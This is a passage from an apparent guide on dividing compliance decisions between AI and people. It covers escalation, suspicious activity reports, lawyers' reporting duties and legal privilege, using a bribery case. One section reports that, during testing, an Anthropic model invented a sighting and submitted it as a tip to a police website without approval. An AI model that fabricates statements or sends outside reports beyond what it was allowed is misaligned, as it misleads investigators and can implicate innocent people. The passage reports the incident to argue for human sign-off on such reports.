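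A person with the right to make a decision may have little control over it in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an economic distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers still sign off on the decisions. If an AI system writes a memo giving the general counsel only two options, "close the matter" and "issue a warning", the system has already ruled out a wider investigation.

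### The case against requiring a person

Human judgement varies far more than most managers expect. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, who call unwanted variation in judgement "noise". They asked 828 senior executives how much expert judgements differ, and the median answer was 10%. At one insurance company, the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters assessing identical claims. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of their book, reports that where the average criminal sentence was seven years, the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

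None of these people were compliance officers, but there is little reason to think compliance officers are immune. Whether the six payments lead to an investigation may depend on which analyst is working that day.

Language models vary much less than human judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* gave two fictional criminal cases to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, and the models' sentences were significantly closer together than the judges'. Katz and Zamir also found far less variation among models. In another experiment that Posner described, judges had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. They reached inconsistent results and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models made no errors.

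AI can also come closer to the shared view of experts than a single expert does. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated managerial advice, and the average correlation between two of them was only 0.158, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An AI rater's correlation with the experts' average was 0.715. Comparing these figures exaggerates the AI's advantage, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. Given how little pairs of experts agreed, one expert should correlate at roughly 0.34 with the average of 16 others, which is still only about half the AI's figure.

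People have other weaknesses. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms could improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions. Reviewers inside a company may also have conflicts of interest, such as a bonus that depends on the distributor's sales. The European Union's *Article 11 Compliance functions* (2024) requires banks and other covered businesses to protect their compliance officer's decisions from undue commercial influence.

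A required sign-off can make the results worse. Suppose software closes 10,000 alerts and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, or 833 hours, and catches 30 of the 50 errors. If she also reopens just 1% of the alerts that the software closed correctly, she adds about 100 new errors, and the total rises from 50 to about 120.

In FinTech Global's article, Alex Mercer of Zeidler Group argues that any compliance decision could in principle be safe to automate, if the company is willing to accept the consequences of getting it wrong.

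### How far the replies go

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, whatever their consequences. The reviewer's 100 needless reopenings might take an hour each, while one of the 30 alerts she rightly reopened could conceal a bribe. For alerts about duplicate lunch receipts, though, catching a wrongly closed one is unlikely to be worth much, so the objection to human review holds. A company that wants a person to sign off on routine decisions should be able to show which errors this review catches.

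Consistency also makes a model's mistakes easier to exploit. If a model always accepts payments labelled "marketing support", a sales manager who discovers this can use the label for every bribe. The manager could not rely on getting bribes past ten analysts who each overlook a different tenth of improper payments. Models are not consistent in every respect, however. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) examined disability assessments and found that neither the experts' nor the models' decisions on benefits were related to their own ratings of functioning, although one would expect people with lower functioning to qualify more often.

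Experts sometimes disagree without either making an error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI responses about mental health. On one factor, the third expert gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the first expert had scored 4. They were applying different standards, and an average of 3 would have matched neither. Two compliance officers may differ in the same way over whether a warning is enough for a first offence. A model can apply either view consistently, but a person with authority has to choose between them.

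Disagreement can also show that a case is close. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that doctors disagreed about 22.5% of the cases in a medical AI test. Consistent differences between doctors, such as strictness, accounted for 2.4% of the variation, while 81.8% arose at the level of the individual case. If two compliance officers disagree about the distributor, their manager learns that the matter deserves more work, but a model that gives the same answer every time provides no such warning.

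These replies do not justify relying on human judgement in every case. Where a company can measure accuracy and errors do little harm, the better performer should do the work, and that will increasingly be the AI. Mercer's argument is weaker when the consequences fall on someone outside the decision. The equipment maker may be willing to accept a wrongful dismissal, but the employee has not agreed to it. A company's appetite for risk also cannot override a law that reserves the decision for a person.

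### The questions, in order

AI can do most of the work on a decision without having the authority to make it. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) themselves separated how much work an AI should do from who should make consequential decisions. Three arrangements are enough for compliance. The company can automate the decision and check a sample of the results, have AI propose a decision and a person approve it, or have a person decide with AI as a source of information.

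The following questions lead to one of the three. Questions of authority mostly come early because no test result can change the answers.

1. Does a law or professional rule reserve the decision for a person? If so, a person decides. If it requires only human review, a person must at least approve, and a later answer may demand more.
2. Does the decision favour one party at another's expense in a way that no existing policy settles? If so, a person decides.
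3. Does it depend on facts that the AI cannot obtain? If so, someone who has those facts, or can get them, decides.
4. Will someone have to defend this particular decision to a court, an authority or the person it affects? If so, a person must at least approve it.
5. Would an error be hard to notice or hard to undo? If so, a person must at least approve.
6. On the company's own past cases, does the AI apply the standard at least as well as the staff who apply it now? If not, a person must at least approve. If it does, and no earlier answer calls for a person, the company can automate the decision and sample the results.

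A company should decide in advance which types of decision need a person. If it lets the AI handle easy cases and pass on the hard ones, it relies on the AI to recognise a hard case. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked four language models to judge what an automated checker can and cannot verify. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but drew the boundary in different places, and no model was consistently the most cautious. A company therefore can't avoid this problem by choosing the most cautious model. It can let the AI send extra cases to a person, as long as the AI can't remove any that the company has reserved for one.

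The company needs to review the answers about facts, errors and performance whenever it changes its model or gives the model access to new records. The other answers change when the law or the company's policy changes.

### Six tasks

| Task | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a duplicate alert | Automate and sample | Easy to check and reverse |
| Drafting a suspicious activity report | AI proposes, a person approves | Someone must answer for the report |
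| Setting a threshold | A person decides | Trades the company's costs against harm to others |
| Closing an investigation | A person decides | Facts outside the record |
| Waiving privilege | A person decides | The right belongs to the client |
| Dismissing an employee | A person decides | The employee's interests, and in some places the law |

A company can safely automate the closing of duplicate alerts only if it defines "duplicate" narrowly, as two alerts about the same payment. If the software also treated alerts about separate payments of the same amount to the same supplier as duplicates, it would close five of the six alerts about the distributor and hide the pattern that made the payments suspicious. The software should also link each closed alert to the one that stays open, so that an analyst can reverse the closure.

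The equipment maker would not normally file a suspicious activity report, but its bank might file one about the distributor. AI can draft the report, and an investigator should check it against the evidence because the bank cannot easily take it back after sending it. Whether to file at all is a separate decision. The European Union's regulation requires banks to record that assessment, including the information they considered, even when they decide not to report.

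A person needs to choose compliance thresholds because a higher threshold saves the company money, while the cost of a missed bribe may fall on investors or on the hospitals that overpay. *Where Humans Must Remain in the Loop of AI Automation (For Now)*, a blog post by the software company Hyperproof, also reserves thresholds for people, but because algorithms cannot calculate a company's appetite for risk. That reason may not last, since a current model could probably estimate from past decisions what the company has tolerated. Once a person has set a target, such as finding 95% of improper payments above $50,000, software can propose adjustments to meet it.

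The decision to close an investigation often depends on whether a witness was believable and whether anyone failed to ask an obvious question. A wrong closure is also hard to notice because people rarely reread closed files. But in some small matters, AI can propose closure and a manager can approve it, for example when an employee has admitted claiming the same $40 lunch twice and has repaid it.

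Privilege belongs to the company as the client, so someone with authority to act for the company must decide whether to waive it, on a lawyer's advice. AI can list the documents affected and summarise what each would reveal. An agent with access to those documents should not have permission to send them outside the company, because it could disclose them before anyone has decided whether to waive privilege.

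For dismissal, California's law sets a minimum that a company should probably exceed. An employer that relies primarily on AI must have a person corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews, and may not use a result that the person cannot corroborate. The law would allow AI to propose a dismissal and a manager to approve it. But the employee could lose their job and may know facts that appear in no file, such as that a supervisor ordered the payment. The manager should hear the employee's account and form a view before reading any recommendation from the AI.

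### When the questions conflict

Suppose a seventh payment of $200,000 to the distributor is due to leave the equipment maker's bank account at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The monitoring system flags it at 5:50, and nobody who can judge it is available until Monday. The AI does not have the facts needed to tell whether the payment is a bribe or an honest commission. If it is a bribe, the company will probably never recover the money and will have paid despite a warning. If it is honest, refusing it could damage the distributor's business and delay equipment that a hospital needs.

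Missing facts and competing interests are both reasons for a person to decide. The difficulty of undoing an error would normally be another, but here it is also a reason to let the software act, because the money will leave if the software has to wait for a person.

The company can let the software hold the payment until noon on Monday, which the company can reverse, and leave the choice between paying and refusing to a compliance officer. Even a short hold can cause problems. The distributor may notice the delay and start deleting messages, or the contract may impose a penalty for late payment. An executive should therefore decide in advance which payments the software may hold and for how long, and name the person who must review each hold. The company also has to decide what happens if that person does not respond by noon. Releasing the payment automatically would send a possible bribe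 without anyone's review, and holding it indefinitely would amount to refusing it. For a payment this large, the matter should pass at noon to a more senior officer on call, and the hold should continue until that officer decides.

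## Deciding whether to escalate, to whom and when

The officer who takes over the held payment on Monday has to decide who else should know about it. Escalating it gives it to someone who can do more, such as hire outside lawyers or question a senior manager. It also creates evidence of when the company knew about the problem, and several legal duties start once the company knows.

### The procedure

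In the equipment maker's case, the regional sales head approved all six payments to the distributor. A compliance team can handle such a matter in six steps.

1. Confirm the facts. AI can collect the contract, invoices and approvals, and link each statement in its summary to a record. An analyst checks those records and looks for an innocent explanation. The distributor's contract promises a commission of 8% of sales, so each $200,000 payment should match exactly $2.5 million in sales, but the sales records show a different figure every time. The analyst does not have to prove bribery. Once the obvious innocent explanations have failed, she should pass the matter on, because asking more questions alone could alert the people involved.

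2. Judge how serious the matter would be if the suspicion were correct. AI can report that the distributor sells to public hospitals, whose staff may count as foreign officials, and can find similar past cases. A person decides how much weight to give a severe but uncertain harm. The payments come to 0.06% of the company's revenue and would look minor in a ranking by amount, but bribing a foreign official is a crime whatever the sum.

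3. Identify anyone implicated. AI can list everyone who requested, approved or recorded the payments, and everyone whose bonus depended on the distributor's sales. A person adds relationships that no record shows and decides whom to keep out of the matter for now. Keeping someone out is a precaution and implies no finding of guilt.

4. Choose the recipient. AI can suggest names from the company's escalation policy and show how each is connected to the payments. A person chooses someone who has the authority to act and no stake in the outcome.

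5. Set a deadline. AI can calculate legal time limits and list coming events, such as the next payment, the next quarterly report or a manager's last day at the company. A person decides which of these matters most, and what happens if the recipient does not reply.

6. Record the decision. AI can fill in the times, names and documents, and preserve its own recommendation. The person who decided should write the reasons, since AI may supply a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. A decision not to escalate needs a record too, or nobody can tell later whether the analyst dismissed the matter or forgot it.

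For small matters, the company can settle most of this in advance. A policy might send every duplicate meal claim under $100 to the employee's manager within a week.

### When the usual recipient may be involved

The equipment maker's software normally sends a query about a flagged payment to the person who approved it, with a copy to the regional compliance manager. This works for most alerts because the approver usually knows what the payment was for. Here the approver is the regional sales head, and the query would warn him, so he could delete messages or agree on a story with the distributor. The regional compliance manager is not a safe alternative, because she reports to him.

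The analyst should therefore turn off the automatic query and take the matter outside the region. She should normally report it to the chief compliance officer and the general counsel at the same time. If the chief compliance officer approved the distributor, the general counsel negotiated the contract, or the chief executive pushed for the deal, she should report it to the chair of the audit committee instead. She cannot safely ask possible suspects whether they were involved, so if the records leave real doubt about a recipient, she should go one level higher.

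Banking regulation contains a version of this rule. When a US national bank reports a suspected crime by one of its directors or executive officers, management must inform every director who is not a suspect and must not inform the suspect.

Someone who had no part in the misconduct can also be a poor choice to receive an escalation if they have a financial interest in the outcome. The head of a business line, for example, can end a customer relationship but often has a bonus that depends on keeping it. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for breaches of money-laundering and sanctions law. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), staff had escalated some risks to the officer in charge of money-laundering compliance and to the head of the business line, but the risks persisted. The bank had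 also put revenue first by softening compliance recommendations to drop a customer.

Software can also expose the matter to the wrong person. If the regional sales head asks the company's AI assistant for news about the distributor, the assistant may quote the analyst's memo. The analyst should restrict access to the case file before putting anything in it, and check which AI tools can search it.

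Employees who find every internal route blocked can report outside the company. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs a whistleblower programme that may pay 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, according to Legal 500's *AML Whistleblowers* (2026). FinCEN already accepts tips but will not pay awards until it completes its rules. The programme covers money-laundering and sanctions law, so someone reporting bribery at the equipment maker would more likely go to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has its own programme.

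### Suspicious activity reports

For banks, the law sets both a standard for outside escalation and a deadline. The federal rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that total at least $5,000. A bank must report them to FinCEN if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or someone is disguising its criminal origin;
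- someone designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

Because the rule covers "reason to suspect", a bank can breach it by having facts that should have made it suspicious, even if no employee actually suspected anything. The last ground also requires the bank to look into the background and purpose of the transaction. A high score from a model may prompt that work but cannot replace it.

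The bank must report within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report. If it had identified no suspect on that date, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must report within 60 days in any case. For an urgent matter, such as ongoing money laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. A national bank must call its supervisor too, under a separate rule that Casemine reproduces. Software can reliably track these deadlines, but a person has to decide when the facts were sufficient to start the 30-day period and whether the matter is too urgent to wait for a written report.

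Banks and their staff may not disclose a report, or any information that would reveal that one exists. What an AI tool is permitted to access is therefore a legal matter. A customer-service chatbot with access to investigation files might tell a customer that his payment is late because the bank has reported it. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* notes that banks may share reports with staff abroad only in limited circumstances. An internal tool that lets all compliance staff search all files could therefore show a report to someone who has no right to see it.

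The equipment maker will not learn whether its bank has filed a report about the distributor. If the bank asks what the $200,000 payments were for, the company should escalate the matter and not leave the answer to the regional sales head.

FinCEN has been trying to reduce the burden of reporting. In October 2025 it issued guidance telling banks that they need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*. EU law requires a record of such decisions. A US bank that uses AI to recommend whether to file should probably keep one anyway, because it could not otherwise compare the AI's recommendations with its investigators' decisions.

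FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that supervisors focus on significant or systematic failures in a bank's programme instead of technical breaches. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, the proposal also favours banks that produce useful results with innovative methods, including AI. The rule would take effect a year after FinCEN issues a final version. Banks would be unwise to read it as a promise of leniency, since the Bank of America penalties came six months after the proposal.

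### Lawyers' duty to report up

A lawyer who learns of the distributor payments may have a duty to escalate them, whatever the company's policy. In 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress directed the SEC to make lawyers who find evidence of serious violations report it within the company. The resulting rule, 17 CFR Part 205, covers in-house and outside lawyers who represent a listed company before the SEC, including those who advise on its filings.

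The duty begins when a lawyer becomes aware of credible evidence of a material violation of securities law, a material breach of fiduciary duty, or a similar violation. GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel* says the evidence must make it unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. A lawyer can therefore have a duty to report while still unsure, but suspicion alone is not enough. An alert with a score of 0.91 would almost certainly not meet the test. Six payments that do not match the contract, together with an email asking the distributor to keep its invoices "general", might well meet it. Recording bribes as commissions would falsify the company's books, which securities law prohibits.

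The lawyer reports to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must then look into the evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the company responds appropriately if it stops the violation and deals with its effects, or if it has a lawyer review the evidence with the consent of the board or a suitable committee. A reasonable conclusion that no violation occurred is also enough.

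Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a lawyer who gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that reporting to the two executives would be futile may go straight to the directors. A junior lawyer can meet the duty by telling a supervising lawyer, who then becomes responsible for it.

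AI can find the evidence and remind the lawyer that three weeks have passed without an answer, but it cannot decide whether an answer is adequate. For example, a chief legal officer might reply that the sales team "has confirmed the payments were proper". A model could log that as a response, while a lawyer should notice that the confirmation came from the person who approved the payments.

### What directors and officers must do about red flags

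Once a warning reaches the board, the directors have their own duties. For companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large US companies are, the leading case is *Caremark* (1996), which involved a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed the standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), under which directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides.

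This standard is hard for shareholders to meet because they must show bad faith, not just carelessness. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after failing to file suspicious activity reports. The shareholders lost because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

Shareholders got further in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case brought after three people died from eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell had tests, inspections and written procedures, much as a company today might have good monitoring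 software, but it allegedly had no system for reporting the results to the directors.

In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information and report red flags upwards. This duty is usually limited to their own area of responsibility, but an especially serious warning may oblige them to report a problem in another department. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem.

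At the equipment maker, AI could prepare a quarterly summary for the audit committee, and it would be reasonable to let software count the alerts and chart the trends. The directors should decide which matters must reach them in full, regardless of how the software ranks them. Suspected bribery of officials should be one of those matters, because the company sells to public hospitals. The minutes should show what the directors asked and what they told management to do, because a shareholder's case may later depend on whether they responded.

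### Whether an unread alert counts as notice

Suppose the system had flagged the distributor's second payment a year ago, but nobody had opened the alert, so no one at the company knew about it. It is unsettled whether the company itself had notice, and the answer may depend on which law applies.

There is a good case that it did. The company chose the software, received the warning and could have read it at any time. If unread alerts never counted, a company could protect itself by hiring too few analysts. The phrase "reason to suspect" also seems to cover this situation, since it does not require anyone to have formed a suspicion. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America explains that in civil cases under US money-laundering law, the government can establish a wilful violation by showing reckless disregard or wilful blindness, without showing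 that the bank knew it was breaking the law.

But an alert is often weak evidence. In the earlier example of 100,000 payments a quarter, about 92% of alerts at the higher threshold were for proper payments. If every alert gave the company notice, more sensitive monitoring would create more legal risk, and companies would have a reason to buy less sensitive systems. The law also usually attributes knowledge to a company through its people. Under the US law against foreign bribery, a person who is aware of a high probability that a payment will reach an official is treated as knowing that it will. An alert that no one has opened does not make anyone aware of that probability.

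US bank regulators have accepted part of this argument. Under their joint examination manual, the 30-day period for filing a suspicious activity report begins when the bank, through its review or otherwise, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is reportable, not when software highlights the transaction. The regulators also expect that review to be prompt, so a bank cannot put off the deadline indefinitely by leaving alerts unread.

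The closest recent case is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) against the broker Merrill Lynch. Merrill relied on software, run by its parent Bank of America, that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more. If a group stayed below 20, the software retired its alerts after 13 months without an investigation. The uninvestigated activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars and included transfers in large round amounts and transfers with no apparent purpose.

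The SEC found that Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that some low-scoring groups would lead to reports. It based this on the unread alerts and on samples of low-scoring groups that the two firms had regularly examined. In those samples, some kinds of low-scoring group produced reports at a higher rate than groups above the threshold. The samples had shown the problem by April 2020, but the firms left the threshold unchanged until December 2023. Merrill paid $7.5 million without admitting the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning.

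The order leaves a gap, since a company that never takes a sample would not have this evidence against it. A bank would gain little protection by not sampling, because US law requires banks to test their programmes independently, and a decision not to look could itself be evidence of wilful blindness. A company outside banking has fewer explicit duties, but prosecutors would still ask why it bought a monitoring system and ignored the results.

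On balance, an alert should not count as notice as soon as it appears, but the case for treating it as notice grows stronger as the alert gets older and as the company learns that alerts of that kind are often right. The case also depends on what the alert contains. A company learns very little from a bare score, but if a language model has attached the contract, the mismatched sales figures and the email about the invoices, the company already holds most of what an investigator would need. A court would probably have less patience with a company that left that file unopened for a year. As AI produces fuller alerts, the defence that nobody had read them is likely to weaken.

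The equipment maker could reduce the uncertainty by requiring someone to open every alert within five working days and automatically sending any older alert to the chief compliance officer.

### Too much escalation and too little

A nervous compliance team might respond to these duties by escalating everything. Suppose 400 matters remain after triage each quarter, four of them are serious, and the chief compliance officer has 40 hours to read whatever the team escalates. If the team escalates all 400, each gets six minutes. If it escalates only 20, each gets two hours, but the team might leave out one of the four serious matters.

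Too much escalation is easier to notice than too little, because the recipient complains. It also harms people who have done nothing wrong, since their names keep appearing in front of senior executives. When too little is escalated, nobody complains, and the company may learn of the missing case from a prosecutor. In extreme cases, too much escalation can hide a serious matter as effectively as not escalating it, because the recipient spends only six minutes on it.

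Bank of America had both problems. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that from 2019 to 2023, the bank never escalated between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity its system captured. In 2024, it also had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned. The system followed fixed rules, and it is unclear whether the bank used AI. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass suspicious activity to investigators.

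Staffing seems to have driven much of this. When the bank finally lowered its thresholds, it expected to conduct twice as many investigations and need about 750 more staff, according to Legal 500. In an earlier adjustment, the bank had aimed for "case load reduction" and accepted a "permissible" loss of reports. A company has to keep its escalations and capacity in balance, but if it does so only by cutting escalations, the number of investigators determines how much crime it reports.

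AI can make over-escalation worse. An analyst who had to write each memo herself would drop the weak cases to save time, but a language model can write 400 polished memos in an afternoon, and the weak cases will look about as convincing as the strong ones. The company can limit this by requiring the analyst to explain in two or three sentences, in her own words, why the matter needs someone more senior.

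Analysts should escalate some matters regardless of score or workload. For the equipment maker, these would include any suspicion about an executive, any possible payment to an official, any danger to patients and any sign of retaliation against an employee who raised a concern. For everything else, the team can use the outcomes of past escalations as a guide. It is probably escalating too much if the chief compliance officer sends back 19 of every 20 matters without action, and too little if every escalated matter turns out to be serious.

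### Software that escalates or closes a matter by itself

Software can also make these decisions with no person involved. In May 2026, a US bank regulator found that the bank CFSB used an automated triage system that "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". The law firm Willkie (2026) reports that some of those alerts should have gone to a person for further review.

Crowley and Priamursky report that Bank of America's system automatically released a payment if its alert matched one that an analyst had already cleared as a false alarm, so the system could repeat an analyst's mistake. If the equipment maker had a similar rule, an analyst who accepted the distributor's first payment as a commission would in effect have approved the next five. A clearance should apply to later payments only if the analyst says so, and it should expire after a set period.

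From July 10, 2027, Article 76 of the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) will require human involvement in some decisions of this kind. Automated systems, including AI, may use only data that the business gathered through its customer checks. Decisions that need "meaningful human intervention" include accepting, refusing or keeping a customer, changing how closely to check one, and carrying out or refusing a one-off transaction. The intervention must ensure that each decision is accurate and appropriate. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where this concerns a report of suspicion.

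The regulation does not define "meaningful", but the stated purpose gives some guidance. Someone who cannot see the evidence, or cannot change the result, cannot ensure that a decision is accurate. The list includes accepting a customer as well as refusing one, so a bank cannot reserve its human reviewers for refusals. Closing an alert is not on the list, so a bank could satisfy this part of Article 76 and still let software close most of its alerts without human review. It would remain responsible for any suspicion it failed to report.

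Sending a report outside the organisation carries a different risk, because the sender may be unable to take it back. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

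No person approved the tip, and nothing in the instructions required approval. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to open or log in to accounts, give personal data, buy anything or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out filling in and sending forms. The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. A more convincing tip might have taken up investigators' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

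Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

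This happened during testing, and the model had no compliance work to do. But a compliance agent with a web browser could make the same mistake with more damaging material. If the equipment maker told an agent to "take the appropriate next steps" on the distributor, the agent might find a regulator's tip form and submit the analyst's memo before anyone had considered self-disclosure or established whether the payments were bribes. A list of forbidden actions offers limited protection, because whoever writes it has to think of every harmful action in advance. The company should instead let the agent draft reports to outside parties but give it no means of sending them. A named officer would check each report against the evidence and then send it. The system should also record the agent's every attempt to contact someone outside the company, so that the company discovers any mistake within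 hours.

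## Protecting and claiming legal privilege when AI is used

When the equipment maker's general counsel receives the analyst's memo on the six payments, an investigation is about to produce hundreds more documents. The company may be able to withhold some of them from prosecutors and from shareholders who sue. Its lawyers first arrange the investigation, including any use of AI, so that privilege can exist. Months later, when someone demands documents, the lawyers decide which to withhold. Careful review at that stage cannot make up for a poorly arranged investigation, because reviewers can claim only the protection a document already has.

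### What the two protections cover

Under US federal law, a communication is privileged if it is between a client and a lawyer, they intend it to be confidential and keep it so, and its purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice. The privilege covers what the client and lawyer told each other, but not the underlying facts. The distributor's invoices do not become privileged when the general counsel reads them, and a prosecutor can still ask an employee about a payment the employee has described to the company's lawyers.

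The leading case on company investigations, *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), began much like the equipment maker's. Accountants found that a subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid foreign officials. The general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them. When the tax authorities demanded the answers, a lower court held that privilege covered only the senior people who would act on the legal advice. The Supreme Court disagreed, because junior employees often have the facts that a lawyer needs. It held that privilege covered what employees had told the lawyers on their superiors' instructions so that the company could get legal advice. Because that privilege belongs to the company, lawyers open an interview with an "Upjohn warning", in which they tell the employee that they represent the company and that the company may later disclose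 the conversation.

Privilege can also cover communications with people who help a lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended it to a client's conversations with an accountant who worked for the client's law firm. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter, whom a lawyer may need in order to understand a client. The privilege does not apply if the client is seeking the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

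Work product works differently.

| | Privilege | Work product |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice | Material prepared because of expected litigation |
| What usually ends it | Disclosure to almost any outsider | Disclosure to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it |
| Whether an opponent can overcome it | Rarely, for example if the client wanted the advice in order to commit a crime | Yes, by showing substantial need and no other practical source, though lawyers' opinions have stronger protection |

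Compliance work often falls outside both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection. The monitoring system would have flagged the distributor whether or not anyone expected a lawsuit, and the analyst wrote her first memo as part of her job. Courts also disagree about investigations that have both a business and a legal purpose. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asks whether legal advice was one of the significant purposes, while the one in California asks whether it was the primary purpose. A lawyer's involvement may not be enough to secure work-product protection. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although a law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have wanted much the same report even if it had not expected a lawsuit.

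### United States v. Heppner

Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, applied these rules to a client's conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, knew in 2025 that he was the target of a fraud investigation. His lawyers had not suggested it, but he used Anthropic's Claude to write reports on what he might argue about the facts and the law. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 of these documents. His lawyers claimed privilege, arguing that he had typed in information he had learned from them, had written the reports in order to talk to them, and had later shared the contents with them.

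Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors on February 10, 2026, and gave his reasons in writing a week later. He found that the documents lacked at least two of the three elements of privilege, and perhaps all three.

The documents were not communications between a client and a lawyer, because Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to defeat the privilege claim. The documents were also not confidential, because the privacy policy Heppner had accepted allowed Anthropic to collect users' inputs and Claude's answers, train its models on both, and disclose the data to third parties, including regulators.

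Rakoff found the third element a closer question. Heppner's lawyers argued that he had used Claude for the express purpose of talking to them, but conceded that they had not told him to use it. The question was therefore whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude tells users that it cannot provide any. The reports did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyers.

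A footnote in the opinion deals with waiver, the loss of an existing privilege. Even if some of the information Heppner received from his lawyers was privileged, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This may be the most worrying part of the opinion for companies. An executive who pastes outside counsel's advice into a personal chatbot account to summarize it could put at risk the privilege over the advice itself, as well as any privilege over the summary.

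The work-product claim failed for a different reason. Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them. Rakoff disagreed with an earlier decision from his own district that had protected material a client had prepared without a lawyer's direction.

He also remarked that the answer might differ if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then "arguably" have resembled a skilled professional acting as a lawyer's agent, as in *Kovel*. This was not a ruling, because no lawyer had given such an instruction. An instruction would also leave the confidentiality problem unresolved, since it would not change the provider's privacy policy.

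Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rightly rejects the claim that any use of AI in a legal matter now waives privilege. Other summaries err in the opposite direction. Mondaq reports that Judge Rakoff left open whether privilege could cover AI used under secure enterprise protocols, but the opinion does not mention enterprise tools. The ruling also did not make the documents good evidence. Law360's *AI Docs Sent By Exec To Attys Not Privileged, Judge Says* reports that Rakoff suggested they could be problematic if used at trial. A jury later convicted Heppner, and the U.S. Department of Justice gave October 7, 2026, as his sentencing date.

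### Four civil cases that protected AI-assisted work

In four civil cases from the same year, courts gave at least some protection to material that people had prepared with AI.

| Case | Who used the tool | Doctrine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Privilege and work product | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan | A plaintiff representing herself | Work product | Court refused to order disclosure |
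| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, Colorado | A plaintiff representing himself | Work product | Preparation can be protected, but he had to name the tool |
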